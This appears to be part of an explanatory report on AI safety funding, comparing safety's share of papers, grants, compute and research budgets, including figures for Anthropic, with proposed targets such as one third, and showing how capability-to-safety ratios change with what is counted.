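Safety's share of papers can be higher or lower than its share of spending. Companies have commercial reasons to keep capability methods secret and fewer reasons to hide safety results, so safety may take up a larger share of their papers than of their research. But a safety project with a few researchers can cost as much as a hundred university papers if it needs experiments on a frontier model. No proposed target is a share of papers, so we can't tell from the 1 to 3 percent figure whether anyone has met one.

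### Grants and public programmes

Safety funding from outside the companies is easier to track because funders usually announce their grants. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has £27 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. This is a fixed sum rather than a percentage of other spending.

The £27 million can still be compared with the one-third call, which was also addressed to public funders. It is a third of £81 million, so a funder that spent more than £81 million on AI research while paying out the £27 million would need other safety grants to reach a third. The comparison works only for a single funder with a known AI research budget. For an international fund, someone would first have to work out each country's or organisation's contribution.

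Estimates of total spending on AI safety are older and rougher. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, while companies and others spent billions on making AI more capable. That was before ChatGPT, and safety teams at frontier companies have grown a great deal since then, so the figure shows how small the field was in 2020 but isn't a reliable estimate of current spending.

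Adding newer grants to company spending would give a more current total but could easily count the same dollar twice. If a company donates $5 million to a nonprofit that spends it on safety research, the money appears in both organisations' accounts. Donated compute causes the same problem, and someone also has to decide what it is worth.

### Ratios of capability to safety spending

People who want to show that safety is neglected often use a ratio, such as 100 or 1,000 dollars for capability to every dollar for safety. If capability and safety make up the whole total, a ratio of r to 1 equals a safety share of 1 ÷ (1 + r). A share of one third is then 2 to 1, 25 percent is 3 to 1, and Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is about 16 to 1.

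Much larger ratios usually include spending on things other than research. The invented company from earlier sections spends $80 million a year on safety, $670 million on capability research and $450 million on chips to serve customers. Suppose it also spends $3 billion this year building data centres and gives $5 million to outside safety nonprofits.

| What is divided by what | Amounts | Ratio |
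| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research by the company's safety research | $670 million ÷ $80 million | 8 to 1 |
| Capability research and serving customers by the company's safety research | $1,120 million ÷ $80 million | 14 to 1 |
| The same, with data-centre construction added | $4,120 million ÷ $80 million | 52 to 1 |
| The same, with only outside grants counted as safety | $4,120 million ÷ $5 million | 824 to 1 |

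All four ratios describe the same company in the same year. Including construction makes the biggest difference to the amount on the left. A data centre lasts for years and will serve customers and safety researchers as well as capability research, so counting its whole cost as one year's capability spending is misleading. The company's yearly cost of using chips may also already include part of what it paid for buildings, in which case adding the construction budget counts some of the money twice.

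Leaving out the company's own safety team has an even larger effect on the ratio. This happens when people divide total AI investment by grants from charitable foundations, the safety spending most visible to outsiders. The result may be a fair measure of how little funding independent safety research receives, but it doesn't measure how much companies spend on safety.

The ratio of capability to safety spending can also mislead if the two figures come from different years. Suppose capability spending was $5 billion in 2020, safety spending was $50 million, and both have since grown tenfold. The ratio is still 100 to 1, but dividing today's $50 billion by the well-known $50 million from 2020 gives 1,000 to 1.

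### Present shares and the targets

The fairest comparison with Anthropic's 6 percent is Hinton's suggestion of about a third of computing power, if he meant research compute. To reach a third with the same total research compute, Anthropic would have to move about 29 percent of its capability compute to safety.

The one-third call in *Science* was about research budgets, which include salaries. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how its research budget divides between compute and people, but it is possible to work out what would have to be true for safety to get a third of it. Let w be the part of the research budget that pays for compute and p the safety share of the rest, which is mostly pay. Then

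safety share of budget = 6% × w + p × (1 − w)

If half of the budget pays for compute, 61 percent of research pay (p) has to go to safety researchers for safety's total share to reach a third. If compute takes more than about 71 percent of the budget, the total can't reach a third even if every researcher works on safety. Anthropic therefore very probably did not meet the one-third target in July, at least by its own definition of safety research. Its share would be higher by an unknown amount under the broader definition in *Science*. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the capital share of their AI research spending, which would give a good estimate of w.

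The AI Futures Project's minimums are shares of all compute. At 3 to 4.5 percent, Anthropic would fall a little short of the initial safety minimum of 5 percent, and it would have to multiply its share by 5.6 to 8.3 to reach 25 percent. The real gap is probably larger, because safety work that Anthropic keeps secret wouldn't count.

The table keeps the company's own estimates apart from figures that others reported, calculated or assumed.

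| Estimate | Kind of figure | Target it can be compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: 6% of AI research compute, one week in July 2026 | Company's own estimate | Hinton's third, if he meant research compute | Would have to be 5.6 times as large |
| Anthropic: about 3 to 4.5% of all compute | Calculated from the 6% and an assumed research share | AI Futures Project: 5% at first, later 25% | Slightly below 5%; far below 25% |
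| Anthropic: 12% of compute for AI-led research | Company's own estimate | None | No target uses this base |
| Anthropic: share of research budget | Unknown | One third, in *Science* | Very probably below a third |
| OpenAI's former Superalignment team: 1 to 2% | Reported by journalists, base unclear | OpenAI's 20% pledge | Covers one team, so it can't settle whether OpenAI kept the pledge |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers | No published figure found | One third, or 25% | Unknown |
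| AI papers: 1 to 3% | Counts of the literature | None | No target is a share of papers |
| Alignment Project: £27 million | Announced fund | One third of public AI research budgets | Depends on each funder's budget |
| Gan: 5% of all compute | Modelling assumption | None | Not evidence of actual spending |
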